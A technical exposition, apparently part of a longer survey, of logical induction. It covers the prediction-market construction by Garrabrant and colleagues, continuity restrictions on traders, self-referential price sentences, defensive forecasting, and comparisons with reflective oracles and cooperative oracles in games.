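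The market is meant to fill a gap in probability theory. The 87,653rd digit of π is determined, but someone who hasn't calculated it might reasonably give a 10 percent probability that it is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, and every true mathematical statement follows from 1 + 1 = 2. So if the digit is a 7, a coherent reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces logical induction after discussing programs that act only if they can prove a certain statement within a fixed budget. Those programs only distinguish proved statements from unproved ones, while logical induction adds degrees of confidence in between.

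### Shares in sentences

A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. The market is a program that lists prices every day. A separate program, called the deductive process, proves theorems over time. By day n, for instance, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

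A trader is a betting strategy. For each day, it specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, based on the prices up to and including that day's. It can sell shares it doesn't own, and then owes $1 for each one if the sentence is true. Traders deal only with the market, which must buy and sell at its own prices. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

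Many sentences are never proved or refuted, so we can't judge a trader only by the shares that pay out, and Garrabrant and colleagues value its holdings in every plausible world. A world labels every sentence true or false, consistently with "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day n if every theorem proved by then is true in it. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

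Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's net worth is never below −$4.50, which is its value on day 9 in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so every share has earned the trader 50 cents. The trader's net worth therefore grows without limit, and the trader exploits the market.

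A trader can also profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose the deductive process proves "A or B" but can never prove either one alone. Ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 together. Once "A or B" is proved, the twenty shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

The criterion weakens an older test of rationality. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner's probabilities should not let a bookmaker place bets that are certain to make money. But a bookmaker can do this by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only someone who knew all of logic could pass. Logical induction considers only betting strategies that can be computed efficiently, and it allows the market to lose a limited amount. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why passing this weaker test still requires good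 predictions. If an efficient method can find a pattern in the truth of sentences, and the prices never come to reflect it, a trader can use the method to exploit the market.

### A sentence about today's price

The market is a program, so arithmetic can describe what it does. A sentence can also refer to itself, by a technique much like quining. For each day n, there is therefore a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents." Running the market program shows whether the sentence is true, and the deductive process eventually proves or refutes it.

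Consider a trader that buys one share of this sentence if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise.

| Price | Sentence | Trade | Profit once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | true | buys 1 | $0.80 |
| $0.49 | true | buys 1 | $0.51 |
| $0.50 | false | sells 1 | $0.50 |
| $0.90 | false | sells 1 | $0.90 |

The trader makes at least 50 cents at any price. Until the sentence is settled, the bet may lose money in some plausible world, but never more than 50 cents. The trader can therefore limit its risk by waiting for each bet to be settled before making the next. If such traders were allowed, every market would be exploitable.

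Garrabrant and colleagues rule them out by requiring a trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices. We can smooth this trader over a narrow band by having it buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and demand 50 − 100V shares at a price of V dollars in between. At 49.5 cents it buys half a share. At exactly 50 cents it demands 50 − 50 = 0 shares, so the market can set that price and lose nothing.

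At 50 cents the sentence is false, so its shares are worthless, but this trader sells none. Narrowing the band doesn't help, because a continuous strategy that buys at some prices and sells at others must trade nothing at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as a limit on how precisely a trader can see prices, so that a small enough change in them doesn't affect its behavior.

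Continuity applies only to the traders. The sentence's truth value still jumps at a price of 50 cents, so the price can never match it. The fixed point here is a price at which the trader has nothing left to gain, rather than a forecast that comes true, as in the election example.

### Permitted strategies

A trader's order for each sentence must be a formula built from rational numbers and prices up to that day, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two values, and the reciprocal 1/max(1, x). These operations are all continuous, and the reciprocal never divides by zero. For example, the smoothed trader's order is 50 − 100V, limited to the range from −1 to 1. A rule such as "if the price is below 50 cents, buy" is not permitted, because the order would jump at 50 cents.

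A trader can often switch to a continuous strategy and lose little profit. Suppose the price of some sentence keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy a share whenever the price is below 40 and sell it when the price is above 60, but its trades would change abruptly at those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues use a continuous version. With these numbers, it starts buying as the price falls below 45 cents and holds a full share by the time it reaches 40. It starts selling as the price rises above 55 cents and holds nothing by 60. It profits from every swing, and because it never holds more than one share, it never risks more than 50 cents. It therefore exploits any market with such swings, and the same argument for other pairs of prices shows that every price in a logical inductor converges.

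The limit on holdings matters as much as the smoothing. A trader that bought 10 shares before one rise, 100 before the next and 1,000 before the one after would also profit every time. But the amount it could lose in some plausible world would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market.

### Prices that leave nothing to gain

To set the day's prices, the market needs to make a given continuous strategy unprofitable. Past prices are already fixed, so the trader's orders depend only on today's prices. Suppose it trades in k sentences. A list of k prices between 0 and 1 is a point in a k-dimensional cube, which is compact and convex. Let V(φ) be the price of a sentence φ, and let T(φ) be the number of shares of φ that the trader demands at today's prices, with a negative number for sales. We define a map that replaces each price with

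V(φ) + T(φ), cut off at 0 and 1.

If the sum is above 1, the new price is 1, and if it is below 0, the new price is 0. The map can add a number of shares to a price because it only has to raise the price of whatever the trader buys and lower the price of whatever the trader sells. The map is continuous because T is, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

At those prices, the trader can buy a sentence only if its price is already 1, because otherwise the map would raise it. Similarly, it can sell a sentence only if the price is 0. So it pays $1 for shares that are worth at most $1, and it receives nothing for shares on which it may owe money. If W(φ) is 1 when φ is true in some world and 0 when it is false, the trader's profit in that world is the sum of

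(W(φ) − V(φ)) · T(φ)

over all the sentences it trades. No term is positive, so the trader can't make a profit in any world. This is the fixed-point lemma.

Suppose the trader demands 1 − 2V shares of a single sentence when its price is V. The map sends V to V + 1 − 2V = 1 − V, so the only fixed point is 1/2, where demand is zero. If the trader instead buys one share at every price, the map sends every V to 1, and the trader pays $1 for a share that can't be worth more than that.

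Another strategy, an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, trades φ against "not not φ," which is true in exactly the same worlds. If φ is priced at a and "not not φ" at b, the strategy buys b − a shares of φ and a − b shares of "not not φ." The map then swaps the two prices, so its fixed points are the pairs with a = b. The trader forces the market to price the sentences equally, but it doesn't determine the common price.

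### Searching for the prices

Brouwer's theorem doesn't give a way to find a fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly may never reach one. With a demand of 1 − 2V, the price can alternate forever, as repeated forecasts did under p → 1 − p. The fixed point may also be irrational, but the market's prices must be rational. If the demand is 1 − 2V², for example, the only fixed point is 1/√2.

The market therefore allows the trader a profit of at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. It goes through the possible lists of rational prices in a fixed order and takes the first that meets this condition. Each list takes finitely many steps to check, because k sentences have at most 2ᵏ combinations of truth values. The search always succeeds because the trader's best possible profit is at most 0 at the fixed point and varies continuously with the prices, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ at rational prices close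 enough to the fixed point.

A trader with a demand of 1 − 2V buys 0.02 shares at a price of 49 cents. If the sentence is true, the trader makes 0.02 × 0.51, or about 1 cent. The market could accept this price on day 6, when the profit limit is about 1.6 cents, but not on day 7, when it is about 0.8 cents. However many days pass, the allowed profits add up to less than $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never reaches 1.

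Fletcher (2017), in *Existence Proof of Logical Inductor*, instead describes the tolerance as a requirement that the trader buy only at prices above 1 − 2⁻ⁿ and sell only at prices below 2⁻ⁿ. That would rule out buying at 49 cents on any day, because the buying threshold is 50 cents on the first day and rises from there. The original condition limits the trader's profit rather than the price, so it allows a small purchase at any price.

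The market is computable because of this tolerance. Rounding 1/√2 to 0.707 made an oracle's answers wrong, because the reflective conditions require certainty as soon as a probability is even slightly above the threshold. Here, the same rounding gives the trader a demand of about 0.0003 shares and a profit of less than a hundredth of a cent.

### Combining all the traders

The market described so far is protected against one trader, but a logical inductor has to withstand every efficiently computable trader. Garrabrant and colleagues combine all of these traders into a single firm and set prices to protect against that firm. Just adding up the traders' orders wouldn't work, because one trader's unlimited losses could offset another's gains.

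The construction starts with a list of the traders. No program can tell in general which programs run in polynomial time, so the list includes every program paired with every polynomial time limit. If a program doesn't produce a valid strategy within its limit, its entry trades nothing that day. Every entry is then an efficiently computable trader, and every such trader appears on the list.

A budget rule limits each trader's losses to a budget of b dollars by shrinking any order that could take the trader's net worth below −b in some plausible world. Suppose the budget is $2 and the trader has already lost $1.50 in one plausible world. If its next order could lose another $2 in that world, the rule cuts the order to a quarter of its size, so it can lose only the remaining 50 cents. From the next day on, the rule blocks all the trader's orders, because the full-sized order would have taken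 its net worth to −$2 or below. The rule doesn't affect traders that stay within their budgets. Its scaling factor uses the reciprocal 1/max(1, x), so the reduced orders are still continuous and permitted.

The budget a trader needs can't be known in advance, so the firm includes every trader with every whole-dollar budget. The kth trader starts on day k, and the firm multiplies its orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ when its budget is b. The firm can't lose more than $2 in any plausible world, because the sum of b · 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b is 2.

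Suppose the tenth trader exploits the market and its net worth always stays above −$5. The firm includes it with a budget of $5 and a weight of 2⁻¹⁵, or 1/32,768. When this trader has made a million dollars, it contributes about $30 to the firm, and the rest of the firm can lose at most $2. As the trader's profits grow without limit, so do the firm's. In general, if any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, the firm does too.

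The firm can work out its orders in finite time even though there are infinitely many budgets. On any day, only finitely many traders have started, and a program can calculate a limit on what each could have lost so far. Every budget above that limit leaves the trader's orders unchanged, so the firm multiplies those orders by the total weight of all such budgets.

On the morning of day n, the algorithm computes the firm's strategy from past prices, then searches for prices at which the firm can make at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The firm therefore never makes more than $1 in total, so neither it nor any efficiently computable trader exploits the market, which makes the algorithm a logical inductor.

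The algorithm is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues don't give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They also prove that, for any logical inductor, no program can calculate how long each theorem's price will take to get close to $1 and stay there. Such a program would let us determine whether any given sentence is provable, by searching for a proof while watching the sentence's price. If there is no proof, the price stays below some number less than $1, so it would eventually miss a deadline that a theorem's price would have met. But Peano arithmetic and similar theories have no such general test for provability.

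### Defensive forecasting

The same method had already worked for ordinary events. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) studies a game in which a forecaster gives the probability p of an event and a skeptic bets against the forecast. Before each forecast, the skeptic announces a continuous function S that gives the size of the bet for every possible p. The skeptic gains S(p) · (y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the profit on S(p) shares bought at price p, each paying y.

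The forecaster can always prevent a gain. If S is 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p. Otherwise, because S is continuous, it is either positive everywhere, in which case the forecaster announces 1, or negative everywhere, in which case the forecaster announces 0. This is the fixed-point lemma for a single sentence, with the intermediate value theorem in place of Brouwer's. It works even if an adversary decides the outcome after seeing the forecast.

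Vovk and colleagues use the skeptic's betting strategies as statistical tests. One strategy, for example, makes the skeptic rich if the average forecast stays away from the average outcome, so a forecaster who prevents gains from it makes the averages agree. But forecasts that pass only this test can be useless. The forecaster can announce 1 whenever the event has happened more often than forecast, and 0 whenever it has happened less often. The sum of the forecasts then stays within 1 of the sum of the outcomes, but every forecast is a claim of certainty that may be wrong. Because the quality of the forecasts depends on the bets they have to withstand, a logical inductor has to withstand a very large class of traders.

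Calibration is a stricter test. It requires that events forecast at about 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Philip Dawid had shown that no deterministic forecaster can be calibrated on every sequence. In his example, as with the contrary program, the event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. Defensive forecasts approach 0.5 on this sequence. A test that separates forecasts just below 0.5 from those just above would detect the miscalibration, but a continuous test can't separate them sharply enough. Vovk and colleagues add that an observer who measures forecasts with only finite precision can't detect it either.

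They also tried the method on simulated data, using ten steps of bisection to find each forecast. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, whose forecast is roughly the proportion of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change and rose toward 1 after the second, but paused near 0.5.

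*Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the idea to a lemma that Leonid Levin proved for tests of randomness. It also gives a more general version for events with many possible outcomes, which Akimichi Takemura first obtained in 2004. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007) lets an expert's advice depend on the forecast itself, through a continuous function that gives a recommendation for each possible forecast. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a survey, describes the method as correcting past mistakes instead of looking into the future, and uses it to achieve several kinds of calibration.

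The argument that justifies a defensive forecast also justifies each day's prices in logical induction. But logical induction also has to handle sentences that are logically related, some of which are never settled, and to limit traders' losses in every world that is still plausible.

### Randomizing the forecast instead

Forecasters can also deal with bets that jump by choosing their forecasts at random. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives this method from the continuous one by "smearing" the skeptic's strategy to make the strategy continuous. If the event has finitely many possible outcomes, the forecaster never needs to choose among more forecasts than there are outcomes, so two are enough for a yes-or-no event.

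Suppose a skeptic buys one share when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise, and the forecaster picks a forecast uniformly at random between 0.49 and 0.51. Half the time the skeptic buys, at an average price of 0.495, and half the time he sells, at an average price of 0.505. If the event doesn't depend on which forecast came up, his expected profit is only half a cent, and a narrower range would make it smaller.

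Randomizing the price wouldn't protect a market from the sentence about today's price, because the sentence's truth depends on the price the market actually announces. If the random price is 0.495, the sentence is true and the trader has bought it. If the price is 0.505, the sentence is false and the trader has sold it. The trader makes about 50 cents either way. Randomness helps only when the outcome can't depend on the price drawn, whereas restricting traders to continuous strategies works even when it can.

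*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about markets that move against a trader. If the price rises or falls at random with equal probability, a trader who always holds one share expects to gain nothing. But the two sides' strategies aren't best replies to each other, because the opposing market would do better if the price fell. Ordinary randomness also doesn't make every opponent's next move exactly predictable. Reflective oracles offer a more general way for the two sides to reason consistently about each other, but only by changing what the machines can compute.

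### Other markets

Kakutani's theorem lets a market allow some strategies that jump. A trader might buy one share when the price is below 50 cents and sell one when it is above, provided that at exactly 50 cents it accepts any order between those two. Its orders then form a set-valued map with convex values and a closed graph. The market can set the price at 50 cents and choose an order of zero. The same gap-filling made the contrary program harmless, but it means the trader doesn't control which order it places at the jump.

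We can also use Kakutani's theorem to impose rules on a market's prices. In the original algorithm, the prices of a sentence and its negation need not add up to $1 on any particular day. Suppose we want them to, and we also want prices to follow other rules that hold in every world we want to protect the market against. We choose a compact convex set of permitted price lists that includes the truth values in all those worlds. The new map sends a price list V to the permitted lists at which the orders the trader places at V would cost the most. The map is set-valued because several lists may tie. At a fixed point, no permitted list would make the trader's orders cost more than the actual prices do. The truth values in each of those worlds are a permitted list, so the shares can't be worth more there than the trader paid.

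The choice of worlds also affects the market's eventual prices. Every world in the original definition obeys classical logic, so a trader can exploit prices that permanently violate it. The prices' eventual agreement with classical logic is therefore not independent evidence for it.

Meulemans and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem to prove that their reflective universal inductor exists. As in the 2015 proof for oracles, a fixed point makes the oracle's answers agree with the predictions of an inductor that uses those answers. Unlike the daily search for prices, this proof doesn't show how to compute the fixed point.

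*Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* argues that any prices no trader can exploit, whether or not they come from the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, can be represented as the prices of a market in which traders' orders cancel out. Let T be the combined trader that must not be able to exploit the prices, and let M be a second trader that always places the opposite orders. M then loses exactly what T gains. Since the prices are inexploitable, T's gains are limited, so M's losses are too, and with a large enough budget M can keep taking the other side of T's trades forever.

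## What does a logical inductor believe about itself, and how does it differ from a reflective oracle?

A logical inductor's beliefs are its prices, and some of the sentences it prices describe those prices. The definition requires only that no efficient trader can exploit the market, but this determines much of what the inductor can believe about itself. The results concern sequences of sentences, usually with one sentence for each day, because the criterion doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, it is still a logical inductor.

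### Sentences that deny their own price

Let p be a rational number between 0 and 1. For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below p." By the paradox-resistance theorem, the price of χₙ on day n converges to p as n grows.

Let p be 0.8, and suppose the price doesn't converge to 80 cents. Then it must keep returning to values some fixed distance away, such as below 75 cents or above 85. If it keeps falling below 75, a trader can buy one share each time, with an order that shrinks to zero as the price rises from 75 to 80 cents. Every sentence it buys is true, because the price is below 80, so each full share earns at least 25 cents. To limit its risk, the trader never holds more than one share in total of unsettled sentences. It may have to wait before buying again, but it will have infinitely many chances, so its profits grow without bound.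 If the price keeps rising above 85 cents, a trader can sell shares in the same way. Those sentences are all false, so it keeps the money from the sales. Either trader would exploit the market, so the price must converge to 80 cents.

In fact, from some day on, the price of χₙ on day n is within 2⁻ⁿ of 0.8. On day n, a trader has time to write down a number with n digits, so it can place a full order as soon as the price is 2⁻ⁿ below 0.8, and the same argument then applies.

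But the price can't stay at exactly 80 cents, because every χₙ would then be false and a trader could profit by selling. It can't stay just below 80 cents either, because every χₙ would then be true and a trader could profit by buying. A share bought at 80 cents gains 20 cents if the sentence is true and loses 80 cents if it is false, so a buyer breaks even when 80 percent of the sentences are true. The price therefore has to be slightly below 80 cents on about 80 percent of days and at or slightly above 80 cents on the rest.

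Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise with a result called recurring unbiasedness. The gap between the average price and the fraction of true sentences returns arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, so if the gap converges, it converges to 0. The same holds for any infinite selection of days that a trader can make efficiently, even if the selection depends continuously on prices. The fraction of true sentences may still drift away from 80 percent for long periods, because traders can take a long time to find out which sentences were true. But if the selected days are far enough apart that a program can finish running the market for one before the next arrives, the fraction of true sentences on those days converges to 80 percent.

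The market is a deterministic program, so nothing here is actually random, and anyone who runs it for day n can see whether χₙ is true. A trader can't run it in time, because it has to produce its strategy in a number of steps polynomial in n. The strategy does respond to the actual price when the order is placed, but only through a continuous formula, which changes too gradually to separate prices just below 0.8 from prices just above it.

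So no program can compute a logical inductor's prices in polynomial time. If one could, a trader could run it, find out whether χₙ is true, and place a fixed order to buy or sell one share. A fixed order is continuous because it doesn't depend on the price. Diagonalization therefore still limits the market, but it rules out only fast computation of the prices.

### Knowing its own prices

The introspection theorem covers ordinary statements about current prices. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, and let ψₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day n is strictly between aₙ and bₙ." For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to 0, such that on every day n:

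- If the price of φₙ is inside the bounds by more than δₙ, the price of ψₙ is above 1 − εₙ.
- If the price of φₙ is outside the bounds by more than δₙ, the price of ψₙ is below εₙ.

Suppose the market prices each φₙ at about 10 cents. It eventually does this for claims that a very distant digit of π is a 7, if no efficient method predicts those digits. The price of "φₙ costs between 5 and 15 cents today" then approaches $1. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying that sentence whenever the price of φₙ was well inside the bounds.

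The liar sentence shows why the theorem gives no guarantee when the price is within δₙ of a bound. Let φₙ be χₙ, with p = 0.8, and let the bounds be 0 and 0.8. Once the price of χₙ is above 0, ψₙ is true exactly when χₙ is, so the price of ψₙ must also approach 80 cents. Yet on most days the price of χₙ is strictly between the bounds. Without the margin, the theorem would require ψₙ to cost nearly $1 on those days.

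The 2013 reflection principle needed no such margin and applied to every sentence at once, but it came with no way to compute the probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* calls the market's version "self-knowledge" and states it for bounds that a program can efficiently compute in advance. In the longer paper, the bounds can also vary continuously with the prices.

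### Trusting later prices

A market that keeps learning should generally have better prices later, and a logical inductor's current prices reflect this. The results use the market's expectation of an unknown number between 0 and 1, which on day n is the average price of the n sentences "the number is above 0," "the number is above 1/n," and so on, up to "the number is above (n − 1)/n." If the market on day 10 prices the first six sentences at $1 and the other four at $0, its expectation is 0.6.

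Let f(n) be some day after n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the price of φₙ on day n gets arbitrarily close to the market's expectation, on day n, of its price on day f(n). A logical inductor therefore can't go on pricing such sentences at 60 cents while expecting their price to be 70 cents later. Prices may still change a lot, but the market can't keep expecting them to rise or fall on average.

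Under the self-trust theorem, today's market should assign φₙ a probability of roughly at least 95 percent, conditional on φₙ costing more than 95 cents on day f(n), even if φₙ costs only 30 cents today. For example, if the market assigns a 20 percent chance to the later price being above 95 cents, it should assign a probability of at least 0.2 × 0.95, or 19 percent, to the later price being above 95 cents and φₙ being true.

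This is only approximately what the theorem states, because "above" can't have its usual sharp meaning. Garrabrant and colleagues replace it with a continuous threshold function. For a small positive number δ, the function measures how far x is above y:

| Value of x | Ind_δ(x > y) |
|---|---|
| x ≤ y | 0 |
| y < x ≤ y + δ | (x − y)/δ |
| x > y + δ | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the function gives 0 for a price of 0.94, 0.3 for a price of 0.953, and 1 for a price of 0.97. It gives 0 for any price at or below the threshold, and a value between 0 and 1 for a price less than δ above it.

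Let I be this function applied to the price of φₙ on day f(n), with threshold pₙ and a width δₙ. Write E for the market's expectation on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is that

E(φₙ · I) ≥ pₙ · E(I),

apart from an error that shrinks to 0. If E(I) also shrinks to 0, the error can be as large as the quantities being compared, so the theorem then says little about the conditional probability.

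A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5." The later price will be very close to 0.5, so today's price must be too. The claim "the later price is at least 0.5" is the negation of φₙ, so it also has a price of about 0.5. With a sharp threshold, the theorem would require the price of φₙ and its negation together to be at least 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. But the two together are a contradiction, so their price approaches 0.

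With the continuous threshold, I is positive only when the later price is above 0.5. A later price above 0.5 makes φₙ false, so the product φₙ · I is always 0. The theorem then implies that E(I) approaches 0, so the market assigns almost no probability to the later price exceeding 0.5 by a noticeable amount. If we lower the threshold to 0.49 and set δ to 0.005, I is almost certain to be 1, and the theorem requires only that the price of φₙ be at least about 0.49, which it is.

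So the market doesn't always defer to its later prices. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that φₙ is very unlikely given that its later price is exactly 0.5, because φₙ would then be false, but about 50 percent likely given that its later price is extremely close to 0.5. Today's market can therefore improve on the later price when a paradox is about to affect that price.

Testing calibration also requires continuous thresholds, as in defensive forecasting. With p = 0.8, every liar sentence χₙ priced at 70 cents or more but below 80 is true, so a test with sharp cutoffs at those prices would find a bias. A continuous test gives these sentences only a finite total weight over all days, which is never enough evidence to show a bias.

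Trusting later prices is different from trusting the axioms that supply the market's theorems. Suppose a logical inductor is based on Peano arithmetic, and the axioms are consistent. Then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches $1. But the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" converges to a value strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms can neither prove nor refute it.

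### Sentences that confirm their own price

The liar has only one stable price, but other self-referential sentences have several. Let τₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is above 50 cents." At a price of 30 cents, τₙ is false, so a trader gains 30 cents by selling a share. At 70 cents, it is true, so a trader gains 30 cents by buying one. The price therefore can't keep returning to values like these. But τₙ is false when its price is near $0 and true when its price is near $1, so in both cases a share is worth almost exactly its price and traders have almost nothing to gain.

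A price near 50 cents also appears to be possible. As with the liar, the price could be slightly above 50 cents on half the days and slightly below on the other half, in a pattern that no efficient trader can detect. Traders who understand the sentence would buy above 50 cents and sell below it, but their orders must vary continuously with the price, so the orders shrink to zero as the price approaches 50 cents. These three possibilities match the three solutions for a machine that asks a reflective oracle about its own output and returns the answer.

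The criterion allows the market's solution to change from day to day. For example, the market could price τₙ near $0 on odd days and near $1 on even days, since each price would be correct when announced.

Numbers can be defined in terms of the market in the same way. Let Xₙ be 0.8 minus half of the market's expectation of Xₙ on day n, as in the election example. Both the expectation and Xₙ must then approach 0.533, so the forecast comes true. If we instead define Xₙ to equal the market's expectation of Xₙ, every value from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the criterion does not determine which one the market expects.

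The price the algorithm chooses depends on details that the criterion doesn't specify, including how the algorithm lists and weights the traders and the order in which it searches through possible prices. Suppose the firm's only strategy is to buy τₙ above 50 cents and sell it below. The firm makes no profit at prices of 0, 50 cents or $1, so a search that tries 0 first stops there. Another search order could produce a logical inductor with different beliefs about the same kind of sentence.

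### Two ways to handle the liar

Reflective oracles and logical inductors both rely on a fixed-point theorem, but they provide different things.

| | Reflective oracle | Logical inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Outputs of machines that use the oracle | Logical sentences, including ones about programs and prices |
| Consistency | Exact | Approximate |
| Computability | No program can compute one, though some are limit-computable | Computable, but not in polynomial time |
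| When guarantees hold | At once, for every query | In the limit, mostly for efficiently computable sequences |
| Source of randomness | Random answers from the oracle | None; deterministic prices look random to efficient traders |
| Freedom at the threshold | Any probability of answering 1 when the two sides are equal | No guarantee about sentences comparing prices that are too close |
| Several solutions | The choice of oracle decides | The choice of algorithm decides |

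The most important difference is that machines using a reflective oracle can't access its exact probabilities, while in a logical inductor's market, the liar sentence depends on the exact price. Only the traders in that market are restricted in how they can react to the exact price.

The market can allow such sentences because its prices only have to be right on average, not for each sentence. The oracle's implied forecast for the liar machine at threshold 1/2 is exactly correct, since the machine returns 1 half the time. But each liar sentence is either true or false, so a market price of 80 cents is off by about 20 cents if the sentence is true and about 80 cents if it is false.

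When the oracle of Fallenstein and colleagues randomizes, it does so independently on each call. A logical inductor's market prices are the same for everyone, and a program with enough time can compute them in advance, so agents that act on these prices may be predictable to opponents with more computing time.

Garrabrant and colleagues mention in passing a variation that would bring the two designs closer together, but they don't work out its properties. Traders would receive random truth values for sentences instead of seeing the prices, and each sentence would come up true with a probability equal to its price. The chance of any finite set of answers varies continuously with the prices, just as a machine's behavior over a fixed number of steps varies continuously with an oracle's probabilities. The prices would have to be set so that, with probability 1, none of these traders exploits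 the market.

### Shared history and shared method

Jessica Taylor co-wrote both the 2015 oracle paper and *Logical Induction*. Her co-authors on the oracle paper, Benya Fallenstein and Paul Christiano, are thanked in the acknowledgments of *Logical Induction*. Both lines of work also connect to the 2013 reflection principle, which *Logical Induction* cites as one of several ways to formalize the idea that a reasoner should know what she knows.

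That citation doesn't show that the market grew out of reflective oracles. The survey of related work in *Logical Induction* doesn't mention them. It names Ramsey and de Finetti's betting arguments and Solomonoff's theory of prediction as the main influences, and notes a strong resemblance to a 2012 learning algorithm based on prediction markets. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute the market's success with paradoxes to continuity, which they suspect is a general method for reasoners with limited computing power. But in 2005, a decade before reflective oracles, defensive forecasting had already used continuity to protect a forecaster from bets, so the shared method is weak evidence that one construction came from the other.

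## Which decision problems does consistent self-prediction leave open?

Two agents can predict each other perfectly and still end up with a result that neither wants. Suppose each of two players chooses option 1 or option 0. If both choose 1, each gets 1. If both choose 0, each gets 0.5, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. Let y be the probability that the second player chooses 1. Option 1 is then worth y to the first player and option 0 is worth 0.5(1 − y), so her comparison machine returns 1 with probability

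(y − 0.5(1 − y) + 1)/2 = 0.25 + 0.75y.

This is above 1/2 when y is above 1/3, and below 1/2 when y is below 1/3. The second player's machine works the same way, which leaves three solutions.

| Each player's probability of choosing 1 | Probability that each comparison machine returns 1 | Expected payoff for each player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 0.5 |

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle, so with some oracle both players always choose 0. Each correctly predicts the other's choice, and 0 is the best reply to it. Both would get twice as much if both chose 1, but neither can bring that about alone.

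### Choosing among oracles

Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, proposed selecting the oracle by the outcomes it produces, an idea he developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. The method is to give every machine a utility function and look for a reflective oracle that is roughly Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. With such an oracle, both players in the game above would choose 1.

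The ordinary Pareto condition is useless here, because for every machine with a utility function there is another machine with the opposite one. Suppose a jailer wants two prisoners to serve as long as possible. Any change that helps the prisoners hurts the jailer, so every outcome is Pareto optimal.

The solution is to keep track of who depends on whom. One player depends on another if her program, or the program that computes her utility, may query the oracle about the other, directly or through a chain of queries. The jailer depends on the prisoners, but they don't depend on him. A change of oracle counts as an improvement for a player if it

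- makes her better off,
- makes nobody she depends on worse off, and
- leaves everyone who doesn't depend on her exactly as they were.

The jailer's losses no longer count, because he depends on the prisoners and they don't depend on him. The third condition rules out improvements in one game that make players in an unrelated game worse off. An oracle is stratified Pareto optimal for a group of players if no other reflective oracle is an improvement, in this sense, for any of them.

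With finitely many players, we can find such an oracle in stages. We start with a group whose members depend only on one another, keep the oracles that are Pareto optimal for that group, and then narrow the choice further for the groups that depend on it. In an infinite chain where each player depends on the next, there is no group to start from, and there may be no oracle that is optimal for everyone, so we must also allow limits of optimal oracles in the definition. A single oracle then works for all players. It is exactly optimal, not just a limit of optimal oracles, for any finite group whose members depend only on groups of the same kind, which covers almost every game that game theorists study.

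The public version of this proof is only a sketch. Garrabrant planned five posts but stopped because a co-author was turning the material into a formal paper. A reader who couldn't find the paper later asked about it, and Garrabrant replied that he didn't intend to return to the subject.

The theory also has a gap where continuity matters again. Its first results concerned players' strategies, and a separate theorem is needed to show that a good combination of strategies comes from some reflective oracle. The known theorem assumes that each player's probabilities vary continuously with the other players' probabilities. A player who always gives the best reply violates this, since in Matching Pennies she switches from all tails to all heads at 0.5. (For the agents of the 2015 paper this does no harm, because the theorem on choosing answers in advance already supplies an oracle for every equilibrium.)

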